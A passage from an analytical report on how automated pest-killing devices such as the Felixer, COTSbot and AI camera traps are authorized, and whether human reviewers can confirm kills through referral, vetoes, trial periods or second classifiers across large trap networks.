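The APVMA (2023) registered the Felixer's poison cartridge on 22 February 2023. Its notice describes a sealed dose that the Felixer fires automatically when it detects a target, so the regulator knew that nobody would confirm each kill. But the registered product is the gel cartridge, and the notice does not mention how the Felixer recognizes a cat.

Anyone using the device must follow the APVMA's label and any further state rules. The guidance document *Feral cat management tool* adds that nobody should arm a Felixer during the dingo pupping season where a protected dingo population lives. It also warns that older units may pose an unacceptable risk to koalas, malleefowl, Cape Barren geese and small dogs.

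In New South Wales, the EPA's *Pesticide Control (1080 Felixer Cartridge) Order 2022* requires an Authorised Control Officer to assess the risks of the site and the suitability of the user before handing over any cartridges. The user must get the landholder's written consent, record where each Felixer stands, and put up warning signs. Every landholder within a kilometre must receive at least 72 hours' notice, and a new notice every six months. Breaking the order can cost an individual $60,000 and a company $120,000.

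In Western Australia, operators must run a Felixer in recording-only mode for four weeks, twice the minimum in the national guidance. They must submit the results to the state's risk assessor before they can buy the poison, according to the Western Australian Feral Cat Working Group. Dempster reports in *New Felixer Cartridge Approved to Control Feral Cats in Victoria* that Victoria limits the device to specified Crown land and that senior public land managers must apply for a permit.

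### What a complete authorization would contain

No single approval covers everything that an approver of an automated killing device ought to decide, but most of the parts already exist somewhere.

| Item | What the authorization would state | Closest existing rule |
|---|---|---|
| Target species | The species the device may kill | The Felixer cartridge's registration for feral cats |
| Device and software | Model and software version | The New South Wales order, which gives the developer and supplier but no version |
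| Threshold | The setting, and who may change it | The parks service's condition in the Strzelecki trial |
| Tested error rates | Share of targets, and of each vulnerable species, on which the device fires at that site | The 0.5% limit on misidentified non-targets in recording-only mode |
| Excluded areas and species | Where and when the device must stay unarmed, and which species it must never kill | Victoria's limit to specified Crown land; the guidance on dingoes |
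| Expiry date | A fixed date, or the next software change if that comes first | The end date of Biosecurity Queensland's bait permit |
| Logging | A picture of every pass, which the regulator can inspect | The Felixer's own photographs; record-keeping rules for other pesticides |
| Conditions for shutdown | The number of firings at non-targets after which the device must stop | No fixed number in the New South Wales order |
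| Responsible person | One official who answers for the error rate | Victoria's permits for senior land managers |

The most important gaps are that no pesticide regulator appears to fix a classifier threshold or review software updates. The New South Wales order does neither, and Western Australia's published requirements mention upgrades only as part of the lease. The state parks service came closest to fixing a threshold when it insisted on the conservative setting for most of the Strzelecki trial. This shows how an authority can set a threshold and later loosen it, but the parks service did so as manager of the land, for one trial.

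Regulators could extend the modification rule in New Zealand's trap test to cover software. Under the current rule, a trap loses its pass if somebody changes its dimensions, its mechanical force or the way it positions the animal. The Multi-trap's software checks an animal's position before the trap fires, so an update to that check might void a pass, but an update that made the trap more likely to mistake a weka for a stoat would not.

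An authorization also has to specify what its error rate is a percentage of. Pedler and colleagues report that the Felixers in the Strzelecki Desert correctly left alone 99.93% of non-targets, an error rate of 0.07%, well within the 0.5% limit. But that figure includes 2,389 passes by vehicles and 3,527 by tumbleweed, moving plants and the like. For kangaroos on the standard setting, the rate was 2.25%, more than four times the limit. The jarrah forest's rate of 0.7% on the same setting would also have exceeded the limit, although the animals concerned could survive the dose. A separate limit for each vulnerable species would make more sense, with a very low one for koalas and a higher one for kangaroos.

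Someone also has to choose the limit, and opinions about what counts as safe have varied. In an earlier Felixer trial, Moseby (2020) set the limit at less than 5% non-target activations and considered this demanding.

Estimates of how often the device will fire on target animals also need care. In the jarrah forest, Felixers on the conservative setting classed 52% of passing cats as targets in recording-only mode, but only 31% once armed. Wayne and colleagues are not certain why, but a likely reason is that a cat the device readily recognizes can pass an unarmed unit many times, but an armed one only once. An authorization based on the 52% figure would overstate the share of passing cats that an armed device fires on.

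### Approvers may not understand what they sign

In New South Wales, a person who loads a Felixer must complete a training course on the device, but the Authorised Control Officer who decides whether the site is suitable does not have to. The officer's compulsory training covers pest management and chemicals. Even an officer who took the Felixer course would learn about the device from Thylation, which makes and leases it, or from Thylation's contractors. An officer could therefore easily sign on the basis of the maker's assurance, and in that case it is doubtful that the tracing condition is met.

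Supporters of advance approval can answer that an approver needs to know what the device does at the site, not how its classifier works. NAWAC's testers judge a trap by timing a reflex, which they could do without understanding the spring. Western Australia's rule gives its risk assessor four weeks of results from the site, which are probably more useful than training in image recognition. A reviewer who confirmed each kill would not usually understand the classifier either, and would see much less of its record.

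This answer is convincing only if the trial results are reliable. The applicant runs the trial and wants it to succeed, so an assessor who receives only a summary has to trust the applicant's count. The assessor should therefore be able to see the pictures and have someone independent identify the animals in a random sample.

### Approvals may outlive their evidence

The New South Wales order remains in force until the state revokes it. Under the order, a landholder's permission for an agent to use the cartridges lasts at most 12 months, but renewing it requires no new evidence about errors. The device had eleven firmware upgrades in 30 months, more than four a year, so even an annual approval would soon apply to software that nobody had tested at the site.

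Regulators can reopen approvals. The APVMA may reconsider a product's registration or label at any time, according to its *Review Findings Sodium Fluoroacetate Technical Report*. It suspended a list of rat and mouse poisons for a year from 24 March 2026, according to the hardware chain Bunnings' copy of the notice. The active ingredients had been linked to the poisoning of non-target animals, according to RB Magazine's *APVMA announces major changes to rodenticide usage*. Manufacturers have 12 months to propose safer directions or cancel the registration, and householders may not use the suspended products outdoors in the meantime.

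The suspension shows that approval need not be permanent, but it came after the products were in the shops and had apparently poisoned other animals. A better safeguard is to make renewal depend on new evidence. An APVMA permit for the pesticide Antoff has a similar condition, that effects on non-target organisms should be monitored before renewal. Users must also keep treatment records for two years after the permit expires. In Victoria, people who lay 1080 baits must report any non-target animal they poison, according to Agriculture Victoria's *Directions for the Use of 1080 and PAPP Pest Animal Bait Products* (2024). If users of automated devices had a similar duty, the regulator would learn of harm to non-target animals between renewals.

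Software updates are harder to handle, because repeating the recording-only period after each one would take a lot of time. Eleven two-week periods would have taken up 22 weeks of the 30-month Strzelecki trial, about a sixth of it. The maker could save time by running the new software on pictures the device had already taken at the site, and the regulator could require a new field trial only if the results differed. This would work for a camera's classifier but would miss changes in the sensors or the aim.

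### A small error rate can mean many deaths

Even an error rate of 0.5% would cause 45 wrong kills a night across the hypothetical network, or more than 16,000 a year. An official who approves devices one at a time may never see that total. Limits on each device do not solve the problem, because 5,000 Felixers with ten cartridges each would hold 50,000 doses.

The remedy is to authorize the network as a whole and cap the number of deaths as well as the rate. The authorization might allow a certain number of common blackbird deaths a year but require every device in a district to be disarmed after the second kea death. The cap would be needed even with human reviewers, because if they caught two-thirds of the mistakes, the network would still wrongly kill more than 5,000 animals a year.

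A large network makes a change in the error rate easier to spot. If the rate doubled to 1%, wrong kills would rise from about 45 a night to about 90, far more than the usual night-to-night variation. Somebody would still have to check a sample of the firing pictures, because the device wrongly identified all of those animals as targets.

A large network is more worrying when all its devices run the same software. One faulty update could make thousands of traps misidentify kea as stoats on the same night, whereas thousands of volunteers reviewing their own traps would be unlikely to make the same mistake at once. The operator can limit the damage by installing each update on a few devices first and by setting the network to disarm itself when the cap is reached. Neither measure is enough for a population so small that even one death would be too many. The cap there would have to be zero, and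 the authorization would have to keep the traps out of the animals' range or require an entrance too small for them.

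## Mixed arrangements: referring doubtful cases, vetoes and trial periods

A manager who has approved a device, its threshold and its area may still want a person to check a half-hidden animal that could be a cat or a possum, but let the device kill a cat in full view. A programme can therefore require human approval for some kills and not others. Four arrangements add a check to advance approval, and each needs particular equipment.

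| Arrangement | How it works | What the hardware needs |
|---|---|---|
| Referral | The device decides clear cases itself and sends doubtful ones to a reviewer | A score that can be read as a probability, a data link, and a way to hold the animal or find it again |
| Veto window | The device announces a kill and carries it out unless a reviewer objects in time | A data link, a timer, and an animal that stays where it is |
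| Recording-only period | The device logs what it would have killed at a site before anyone arms it | A camera, storage, and a switch that disables the killing mechanism |
| Second classifier | Another program has to agree before the device kills | More processing power or a data link, and preferably a different sensor |

### Starfish robots on the Great Barrier Reef

The COTSbot, an underwater robot that injects crown-of-thorns starfish, is the closest thing to a working example of referral. These starfish eat coral, and there are too few divers to inject them all by hand. Engineers at Queensland University of Technology (QUT) designed the robot to search for up to eight hours at a time and give more than 200 injections.

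According to QUT (2015), when the robot was unsure whether something was a crown-of-thorns starfish, it took a photograph for a person to verify later, and the answer became part of its training data. CIO Australia reported that the robot did this when it could not identify a starfish "with a certain level of confidence", which amounts to a threshold. The person's answer came too late to authorize a kill. But QUT also planned for divers to follow a few days later and kill the remaining starfish, so a person would have decided about many of the doubtful animals while looking at them.

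Cosmos' *Robot delivers lethal injection to crown of thorns starfish* describes how the reef trials began with live approval. A cable connected the robot to a boat with Wi-Fi, so the researchers could look through its cameras, verify each starfish and approve each injection beforehand. Once the robot had done well under supervision, they let it inject by itself and monitored it, moving from per-kill confirmation to something close to policy-level authorization.

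The accuracy figures are high, but readers can infer little from them about wrong injections. An early detector looked for spiky texture, which some corals also have, and reached about 65%, according to ASME's *Underwater Drone Hunts Coral-Eating Crown-of-Thorns Starfish*. The figure was 99% after the engineers had trained a new classifier on photographs and divers' video and the robot had done several hundred runs. IEEE Spectrum's *Poison-Injecting Robot Submarine Assassinates Sea Stars to Save Coral Reefs* had already reported "well over 99%" in 2015, before the reef trials. *Robotic detection and tracking of Crown-of-Thorns starfish* (Dayoub, Dunbabin and Corke, 2015) describes a laboratory test in which a robotic arm moved a camera over life-size pictures of starfish.

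QUT's *Eliminating invasive reef species* reports that the COTSbot and its smaller successor, RangerBot, detect the starfish with 99.4% accuracy, but gives no separate rate for false positives. A robot with that accuracy would make six mistakes in examining 1,000 objects, ten of them starfish. If all six were injections of something else, six of its 16 injections would be wrong. A robot that never injected anything would be 99% accurate on the same reef. Wrong injections matter less here because the poison, according to IEEE Spectrum, is harmless to everything else on the reef. The needle can still stick in the coral, and a diver then has to free it.

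Live approval seems to have ended with the trials. QUT's project page mentions no reviewer and describes the COTSbot as working without a cable and with minimal human interaction. QUT's *Robot reef protector sees a new way to check Great Barrier Reef* (2018), which announced RangerBot, says the robot injects "once the identification is confirmed", but this doesn't necessarily mean that a person confirms it. The injections themselves may have stopped, since the Royal Society of Queensland's *Crown of Thorns Starfish On the Great Barrier Reef* (2024) found no online mention of RangerBot injecting starfish after 2018, when QUT also began using it to spread coral larvae. The reef trials are therefore evidence that approving each kill can work as a stage in testing a robot, but they provide little evidence about referral as a permanent arrangement.

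The cable was probably a bigger problem than the workload, because it tied a robot meant to work alone to a boat with people on it. One person could probably approve two hundred injections in eight hours, which is one every 2.4 minutes.

### When to refer: Chow's rule

Whether a case is worth referring depends on what the mistakes cost. Let p be the probability that the animal is a target. Suppose that a wrong kill costs 100, a missed target costs 1, a referral costs 0.2 (for the reviewer's time) and the reviewer is always right. The expected costs of the device's three options are:

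- fire: 100 × (1 − p)
- hold: p
- refer: 0.2

Firing has a lower expected loss than referring when 100 × (1 − p) is less than 0.2, which means p is above 0.998. Holding fire has a lower expected loss than referring when p is below 0.2. Between those limits, the device should refer the case.

| Animal (invented) | p | Cost of firing | Cost of holding | Cost of referring | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
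| Cat in full view | 0.999 | 0.1 | 0.999 | 0.2 | Fire |
| Half-hidden animal, probably a cat | 0.95 | 5 | 0.95 | 0.2 | Refer |
| Wallaby | 0.01 | 99 | 0.01 | 0.2 | Hold |

Without a reviewer, the device should fire when 100 × (1 − p) is less than p, which means when p is above 100/101, or about 0.99. With referral, a reviewer decides on animals between 0.99 and 0.998, which the device would have killed, and on those between 0.2 and 0.99, which it would have let go. Referral can increase the number of targets killed because the reviewer may approve killing some of the lower-scoring animals, whereas per-kill confirmation at a fixed threshold can only reduce that number.

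This is a version of Chow's rule, from C. K. Chow's work in 1957 and 1970 on classifiers that may decline to answer. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2020) states it for the case in which both kinds of error carry a penalty of 1 and a referral carries a penalty of c, with c below a half. The classifier should then answer only if its best guess has a probability above 1 − c. If c is 0.2, it would refer every animal whose probability of being a target is between 0.2 and 0.8, which might suit a starfish-killing robot whose poison harms nothing else. If a wrong kill is treated as 100 times as bad, the lower limit stays at 0.2 and the upper one rises to 0.998.

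The choice between firing and holding is closest at a p of about 0.99, where either has an expected loss of 0.99. If a referral itself carries a greater loss than that, the device should never refer a case.

Chow's rule also assumes that p is known exactly, which *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) calls impossible in practice. A device has only its classifier's score, and classifiers are often overconfident. To be 95% sure that at most one in 500 animals scoring above 0.998 is a non-target, a tester would need about 1,500 such animals in a row without a mistake. The armed Felixers in the jarrah forest fired at no more than 17 cats in any one trial, so a maker would have to pool records from many sites.

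### Reviewers who err and animals that leave

Reviewers' mistakes increase the expected loss from a referral. Let c now be the share of non-targets that reviewers refuse, rather than the penalty for asking, and let f be the share of targets they refuse. The expected loss is then 0.2 + (f × p) + 100 × (1 − c) × (1 − p). A target that leaves before the answer arrives also counts as missed. If a share q of animals leave and the reviewer is perfect, the expected loss is 0.2 + (q × p).

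| Circumstances | The device should refer when p is between |
|---|---|
| Perfect reviewer, animal stays | 0.2 and 0.998 |
| Reviewer refuses 95% of non-targets and 2% of targets | 0.87 and 0.998 |
| Reviewer refuses two-thirds of non-targets and 2% of targets | 0.977 and 0.997 |
| Reviewer approves everything | Never |
| Perfect reviewer, half the animals leave first | 0.4 and 0.993 |
| Perfect reviewer, four-fifths of the animals leave first | Never |

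The lower limit is very sensitive to the reviewer's mistakes. If an animal is as likely to be a wallaby as a cat, holding has an expected loss of 0.5. Sending its picture to a reviewer who approves a third of non-targets has an expected loss of almost 17, because one time in six a wallaby is killed. With such a reviewer, the device should ask only about animals that are almost certainly targets and leave the most doubtful ones alone.

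Animals that leave before a person answers affect the lower limit less, but they also reduce the upper limit, from 0.998 to 0.993 if half of them leave. The device then kills some animals without asking because asking would probably let them escape. A cage prevents escape but distresses the animal. If the programme counts that distress as a loss of 0.3, the total loss from a referral is 0.5, and the device should refer cases between 0.5 and 0.995. Starfish are an easy case because they move so slowly.

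A reviewer's error rate also varies with the picture. In *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023) studied classifiers that pass cases on to a second classifier that needs more computation. They show that the best rule is to pass a case on only if the second classifier's chance of being right exceeds the first's by more than the penalty set for passing it on. The first classifier's confidence is a poor guide to this if the second is a specialist, good at some cases and bad at others. The same reasoning applies to people. A volunteer who knows cats well but cannot tell one small marsupial from another is little help with a marsupial that has confused the device. If an infrared picture is too blurred for anyone to identify the animal, the device will be unsure and refer it, but the reviewer can only guess.

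Whether a doubtful case is worth referring to a person may also depend on the time of day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, whose specificity (the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared) fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. The paper's own system tracks how often the expert has recently been right and refers fewer cases when that accuracy falls. In tests with simulated experts, it made better decisions than ordinary referral on photographs, chest X-rays and hate speech. A trap network could use this method only if someone later checked the reviewers' answers.

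### Mistakes that never reach the reviewer

Referral cannot save an animal that the device misidentifies as a target with high confidence. The hypothetical network fires on 45 non-targets each night. If 30 of them scored above the upper limit, even a perfect reviewer could save only the other 15.

In *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) distinguish two reasons for a classifier to abstain. A case may be ambiguous, as when a black possum looks like a black cat, or it may be novel, unlike anything in the training pictures. An ordinary classifier's score can reveal ambiguity but generally not novelty, because the classifier has learned only the boundary between cats and other animals, and a strange animal can fall far on the cat side of it. Jitkrittum and colleagues likewise list distribution shift (a difference between the conditions in training and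 in use) as a case where referral by confidence can fail.

A maker can add a separate program that compares each picture with the training set and refers anything unfamiliar, whatever score the classifier gave it. Hendrickx and colleagues point out that such a filter works with any classifier but cannot learn from that classifier's mistakes. The filter would probably stop a device from shooting an echidna if the training pictures included none, but it would not protect a pet cat, which would look familiar. The operator could also refer a small random sample of the confident cases. This would rarely save an animal, but it would show how often the device's confident classifications were wrong.

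### Vetoes

With a veto window, the device notifies a reviewer of its intended target, waits, and proceeds unless the reviewer objects. The animal has to stay put during the wait. The COTSbot's whole strike takes about five seconds, according to ASME, so a useful veto would require a deliberate pause. A starfish would stay in place that long, but a passing cat would not. For a stoat in a cage, the window could last an hour.

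A reviewer who does not respond may have looked and agreed, or may have been asleep. Suppose that reviewers in the hypothetical network look at only half of the 995 proposals in time, and that they refuse two-thirds of the wrong ones they see and 2% of the right ones. With a veto, where silence means approval, the devices kill about 940 targets and 30 non-targets a night. If silence means refusal, they kill about 465 targets and seven or eight non-targets, so missed reviews let predators escape instead of adding wrong kills.

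The proposals that nobody looks at contain about 21 targets for every non-target, so silence should count as consent only if a wrong kill is less than about 21 times as bad as a missed target. That might be true where the only non-targets likely to be killed are common blackbirds. If a wrong kill is 100 times as bad, the ratio used above, silence should count as refusal.

A broken link also produces silence, so the device should start the veto period only after receiving a signal that the picture has reached the reviewer's screen, and should not kill if no signal comes. This deals with flat batteries and poor coverage but not with a reviewer who has stopped looking. In practice, a veto window authorizes kills at the policy level and gives the reviewer an opportunity to interrupt. When a kill goes ahead because nobody objected, it may be that no person made a judgment about that animal, and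 whoever decided that silence would be enough is responsible.

### Trial periods

With a recording-only period, a person checks the device before its first kill. This needs no data link or quick answers, and nobody has to hold an animal. The reviewer can look at the same picture twice or ask a colleague.

A two-week trial, the national minimum for the Felixer, may be too short to show that a device meets the 0.5% limit on misidentified non-targets. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.5%, an assessor would need about 600 passes by non-targets without a single misidentification. A site with 20 passes a night yields 280 in two weeks, and if none were misidentified, that would show only that the rate is probably below about 1.1%. Four weeks, the Western Australian minimum, would lower this limit to a little over 0.5%. These figures are too low if the same few wallabies make most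 of the passes. If a malleefowl walks past only twice in a month, the trial would provide almost no evidence of how often the device misidentifies malleefowl.

Recording-only mode also doesn't test the device's weapon. The log may record that the device recognized a cat, but not whether the gel would have hit the cat's flank. The COTSbot trials tested both recognition and injection, because the robot injected the starfish, but only after a person had approved. A trap maker could do the same by adding a supervised stage between recording and unsupervised killing, with staff at the site to approve each kill. This stage would be expensive, but it would last weeks rather than years.

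The COTSbot researchers decided for themselves when their robot's supervised stage would end, but an outside authority can keep more control. In 2016, a company called Oakford Offshore wanted to test a remotely operated vehicle with an injecting arm on the same reef. According to the Royal Society of Queensland, the marine park authority's permit required on-site supervision for the initial trial and did not let Oakford choose its own test area. That restriction prevents an applicant from picking a site where the device is unlikely to make mistakes.

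A short trial misses the animals that the device will meet in other seasons. A trial in March may include no young animals and no winter coats, so a manager might want to return the device to recording-only mode for a while when conditions change. However, predators go on hunting while the device only takes pictures of them.

### A second classifier as checker

A second classifier could check the first one's proposals within a fraction of a second, at any hour and without tiring. If it checked only doubtful cases, it would miss the mistakes the first classifier makes with high confidence, as human reviewers do under referral. It should therefore check every proposal, and the device should fire only if both classifiers agree. Hendrickx and colleagues describe a related practice of running several models on the same case and abstaining when they strongly disagree. On a trap, cases where the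 classifiers disagree could go to a person.

How much a second classifier helps depends on how often it makes the same mistakes as the first. In the hypothetical network, the first wrongly passes 45 of 9,000 non-targets a night. If the second also passes 0.5% of non-targets and its errors are independent of the first's, both will be wrong about the same animal only once every four or five nights. But if the second wrongly passes half of those 45, 22 or 23 non-targets will still die each night. Two classifiers trained on the same photographs and using the same camera will probably be closer to the second figure. A thermal sensor or a weight plate might share fewer errors with the first classifier than another program using the same dark image would. The second classifier will also reject some real targets, so more of them will escape.

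A general AI model that can interpret images is an obvious candidate for the checker, since it has learned from far more than trap photographs. However, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason for caution. It tested 18 such models on 544 questions that people find easy. The best five answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged about 86% when they had to be right on every repeated run and close variant of a question. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text. Models from different companies also failed some of the same picture questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a photograph had no steam rising from them. Buying the checker from another company would therefore not guarantee that its errors were independent.

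These results probably exaggerate how often a general model would fail on a trap. Kelly and colleagues built the test from questions that at least one model had already got wrong, and counting mugs is a different task from recognizing a stoat. A large model would usually have to run on a distant server, so a trap without a connection could not use it. An agency considering any checker can test it on pictures from a recording-only period by counting the non-target animals that both classifiers mistake for targets. Multiplying the classifiers' separate error rates would give a much lower figure, which would probably be wrong.

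## Whether people can confirm kills across thousands of traps

Confirming a kill requires an available reviewer, an animal that is still there when the reviewer answers, and a connection that can send a picture from the device and return the answer. Reviewers are the easiest of these to supply, even in a large network, because the classifier discards most of the pictures before a person sees any.

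### How large the networks are

New Zealand's largest networks consist mostly of simple traps. The Russell project has 7,500 traps and 10,500 bait stations, according to the Department of Conservation, and Taranaki Regional Council's *Towards Predator-Free Taranaki* counts 14,508 traps in one region. Camera-equipped traps are a small part of such networks. RNZ's *AI cameras in pest traps recognise predators and birds* (2024) describes the Halo Project near Dunedin, which was piloting about 100 AI traps among its more than 4,000 traps. The Department of Conservation's *AI traps for Heaphy a first for DOC* (2026) announced the department's first AI traps, with 35 around huts on a walking track and 40 near two populations of rare snails.

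Felixer deployments in Australia are smaller still. Chambers and Wayne describe a trial of eight units over 14,000 hectares of forest. *Effectiveness of the Felixer grooming trap for the control of feral cats* describes a trial of 20 units in a fenced paddock of 2,600 hectares. In the Strzelecki Desert, Pedler and colleagues recorded 304 firings in 4,642 trap-nights, or one per device about every 15 nights. At that rate, a person approving each firing for eight Felixers would receive a request about every other night.

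Approving every kill would not take many people, even at a national scale. LINZ, New Zealand's mapping agency, reports that Trap.NZ, a website and app for recording catches, helped its members control 700,000 pests in a year. That is about 1,900 a night, which one reviewer could approve in eight hours at 15 seconds each. Most of those traps have no camera, so this calculation only illustrates the scale of the task.

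The number of kills also falls when a programme works. In September 2026, after the Department of Conservation dropped poison from the air, volunteers checked 1,342 trap boxes around Mount Arthur and found one rat.

### Empty pictures and repeat visits

Reviewing everything that sets off a camera would be a much bigger job. *An Evaluation of Systematic Versus Strategically-Placed Camera Traps for Monitoring Feral Cats* reports that cameras at two New Zealand sites took 149,125 images in 2,016 camera-nights. False triggers, in which nothing of interest set off the camera, made up 59% of the images at one site and 65% at the other, and many of the rest showed livestock. At the same rate of 74 images per camera each night, 5,000 cameras would take about 370,000 images a night, and looking at each for 15 seconds would take more than 1,500 hours. Treating a burst of images as one event could save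 much of that time, but the volume would still be a problem. Pedler and colleagues limited how many monitoring cameras they used because a denser array would have produced over 100,000 images a month, mostly of kangaroos and wallabies, which was more than they could sort in time.

One person can cover many cameras if a classifier filters the images. In *A good use of AI*, Hall (2026) quotes Ethan Perry, a field ranger in South Westland, who says that servicing one ordinary trail camera used to take an hour and that checking all 1,000 AI cameras now takes the same time. That is less than four seconds per camera, though it is based on a ranger's estimate, and the rangers are looking for predators rather than approving kills.

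The filter does not prevent repeated requests about the same animal. Predator Free NZ's *AI thermal camera gives new insights for better trapping* describes a trapping group in Hanmer Springs that rented a thermal camera and saw rats inspect traps thoroughly, go partway in and turn around. One hedgehog showed interest in a trap for a week without entering it. If a trap requested approval whenever a target came near, a few curious rats could keep a reviewer busy all night, so it should send a request only once the animal is where the trap can kill or hold it.

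### Staffing the hypothetical network

At 15 seconds a decision, reviewing all 10,000 nightly visits in the hypothetical network would take about 42 hours of labour. Reviewing only the 995 proposals would take about four hours. The real Felixers produced more detections per device but fewer firings. At the Strzelecki rates, 5,000 of them would photograph nearly 19,000 passing animals and objects a night but fire only about 330 times. Reviewing all the detections would take 78 hours, while reviewing only the firings would take less than an hour and a half.

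Reviewers cannot do four hours of work whenever they choose, because each animal needs a decision soon after it arrives. The M/M/c model from queueing theory, in which c is the number of reviewers, estimates how many animals have to wait. It assumes that proposals arrive at random but at a constant average rate, that decision times vary randomly, following an exponential distribution, and that reviewers take proposals in order of arrival. It also assumes that no animal leaves the queue before a decision and that no reviewer takes a break.

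If the 995 proposals arrive over ten hours, 99.5 arrive each hour. One reviewer can handle 240 an hour, so the workload, a, is 99.5/240, or about 0.41. The chance that a proposal has to wait is a, or 41%, with one reviewer and a²/(2 + a), or about 7%, with two. The average wait with one reviewer is 11 seconds, including proposals that do not wait.

These figures depend heavily on how long each decision takes. If reviewers need 30 seconds instead of 15, the labour doubles to about eight hours, but the average wait with one reviewer rises from 11 seconds to nearly two and a half minutes. The wait grows so much because the reviewer is busy 83% of the time and has little time to clear any backlog.

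A constant arrival rate is also unrealistic for animals that become active at dusk. If half the night's proposals, 498, arrived in a single hour, one reviewer would answer 240 and have about 258 left at the end of it. The last animal in that queue would wait more than an hour.

| Reviewers on duty | Share of proposals that wait, constant rate over ten hours | Share that wait in the dusk hour |
|---|---|---|
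| 1 | 41% | The queue keeps growing |
| 2 | 7% | The queue keeps growing |
| 3 | 1% | 48% |
| 4 | 0.1% | 19% |
| 5 | Under 0.1% | 7% |

The busiest hour therefore determines how many reviewers the network needs. Having one person on duty for ten hours every night takes 3,650 hours a year, or about two full-time jobs. Adding four more people for the dusk hour takes another 1,460 hours. This is affordable for a network of 5,000 traps if it replaces enough fieldwork. Checking that many traps monthly takes about 164 visits a day, while checking them annually takes about 14. The Department of Conservation expects the Heaphy traps to need checking only once a year, compared with every month or every four months for the traps they replace.

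Volunteers could share the reviewing, but each would have to be on call all night for very few requests. If a volunteer is asleep when a request arrives, the animal may leave before they respond.

### How long the animal stays

Adding reviewers does not lengthen the time an animal spends in front of the trap. In *Target Specificity of the Felixer Grooming “Trap”*, Read, Bowden and colleagues (2019) found that cats and foxes typically took 250 to 600 milliseconds to get from the Felixer's first activation beam to its second. The Felixer they tested took 150 milliseconds to classify the animal and less than 40 to trigger, and its gel flew at 60 metres per second, fast enough to hit a walking cat up to four metres away.

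The process allows almost no delay. In the Strzelecki trial, a software fault delayed one firing by 60 milliseconds, and the gel missed the cat. A reviewer's 15 seconds is 250 times that delay. At the walking speeds that Read and colleagues report, the cat would be 9 to 15 metres away by the time the reviewer answered.

A reviewer cannot approve a kill if the camera misses the animal, and stoats can run too fast for some cameras to detect. *Optimising Camera Traps for Monitoring Small Mammals* reports a test of four cameras, none of which triggered quickly enough to detect a stoat running at high speed, though three did well with stoats that walked or paused.

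A baited trap allows more time for approval than a Felixer because a rat may sniff around the entrance for a while. A maker could keep the trap locked until a reviewer approved the rat on the screen. But the rat might have left by then, and a weka might put its head in next. The trap would have to check that the animal inside was the one the reviewer had seen, so the classifier would again make the final decision. Without a lock, a mechanical trap like the A24 has no pause in which to request approval.

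| Device | Time available for an answer | What confirmation would require |
|---|---|---|
| Felixer | Less than a second | A different device, because the cat has to be held or the gel has to follow it |
| Baited kill trap with a camera | As long as the animal lingers, which varies | A remote lock and a second check of the animal |
| A24 | None | An added camera and lock |
| Cage or net | Until someone releases or kills the animal | A picture link, and a person who can reach the trap |

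### Sending the picture and the answer

Trappers can already get cheap radio alerts when a trap has sprung. The Department of Conservation describes sensors that can send signals over several kilometres using LoRaWAN, a low-power radio network. Their batteries last two to five years. Most monitoring systems cost $1 to $2 per device a month, or $60,000 to $120,000 a year for 5,000 devices. A new public network removes this charge, though users still have to buy the sensors and gateways.

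A LoRaWAN message holds fewer than 250 bytes, so even a small photograph of 20 kilobytes would need more than 80 messages. Landcare Research's *Remote monitoring of traps and vertebrate pests* describes an older experimental system that sent pictures by slow-scan television, an analogue radio method, and took one to two minutes for each. That is quick enough for a stoat already in a cage, but a passing cat would be gone even if the reviewer answered at once.

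Mobile networks can carry pictures faster but use more power. The NZ Herald compared two mobile services for sensors. A battery can last up to ten years on NB-IoT, while LTE-M carries more data but drains the battery sooner. The newspaper reported coverage for 97.5% of the population, which is a poor guide to coverage in the mountains and forests where many protected birds live. The thermal camera that the Hanmer Springs group rented sends real-time alerts only where there is mobile coverage.

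Devices in remote places can still report to staff. The 1,000 cameras in South Westland send thermal images straight to an office. Local Matters' *The Forest Bridge Trust* describes live-capture cages on a radio network called Celium, which has a range of over 50 kilometres and alerted staff almost as soon as a trap closed. Celium's developer was still testing hubs with a direct-to-cell connection, which links mobile equipment by satellite. Connecting devices from different makers may be harder. *Investigating and Evaluating Predator Free 2050 Remote Communications Pathways Project* (Chen, Hellicar and O'Donoghue, 2025) found that several companies were building their own complete systems and recommended common standards.

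A device that needs approval for each kill can't kill predators while its connection is down. If a hypothetical network were offline for a tenth of its device-nights, an extra 95 targets would escape each night. Felixers in the Strzelecki trial already lost 15% to 18% of their trap-nights to faults, some of them in the charging system, and sending pictures would use more power.

### Holding the animal until someone answers

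Defenders of per-kill confirmation can reply that a device should hold the animal first and kill it later. Bush Heritage Australia, a conservation group, is testing this approach. It announced that the AI-powered HAND trap caught its first feral cat in June 2025, on a reserve in New South Wales (Medianet, 2025). The solar-powered trap sends live updates, which the group expects to save thousands of hours of driving. It appears to be the net that *War on feral cats*, from Australia's environment department (DCCEEW), describes as part of a $1.6 million project.

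New Zealand law limits how long a trapper may leave an animal in a live-capture trap. The Ministry for Primary Industries' *Remote monitoring of live capture traps for vertebrates* (2020) reproduces the rule as of September 2020. Someone must inspect each trap within 12 hours after sunrise every day. A trapper with a reliable electronic alert system may instead inspect the trap within 24 hours of a capture. Whoever set the trap must then remove the animal, care for it properly or kill it without delay, and an individual who fails to do so can be fined up to $5,000.

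The alert cuts the longest lawful wait from about 36 hours to 24. Without it, an animal that enters just after an inspection at sunrise could remain in the trap until 12 hours after the next sunrise. The ministry also recommends treating a trap as sprung unless the system confirms that it is not, so that a broken radio prompts a visit instead of leaving an animal unnoticed.

Even 24 hours is a long time in a cage. Westhoff and colleagues found raised cortisol in wild boar that had been trapped for an average of an hour and a half. The evidence for cats is weaker. *Evaluation of Population Management Based on Trap–Neuter–Return and Trap–Neuter–Adoption Practices* describes a Brazilian project to neuter and release cats, in which workers checked automatic cages every 20 minutes to minimize stress and covered each occupied cage with a sheet. They did not measure how much this helped, but evidently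 thought that hours of confinement would be bad for a cat. Non-target animals would suffer the confinement too, and a native mother held overnight could not feed her young.

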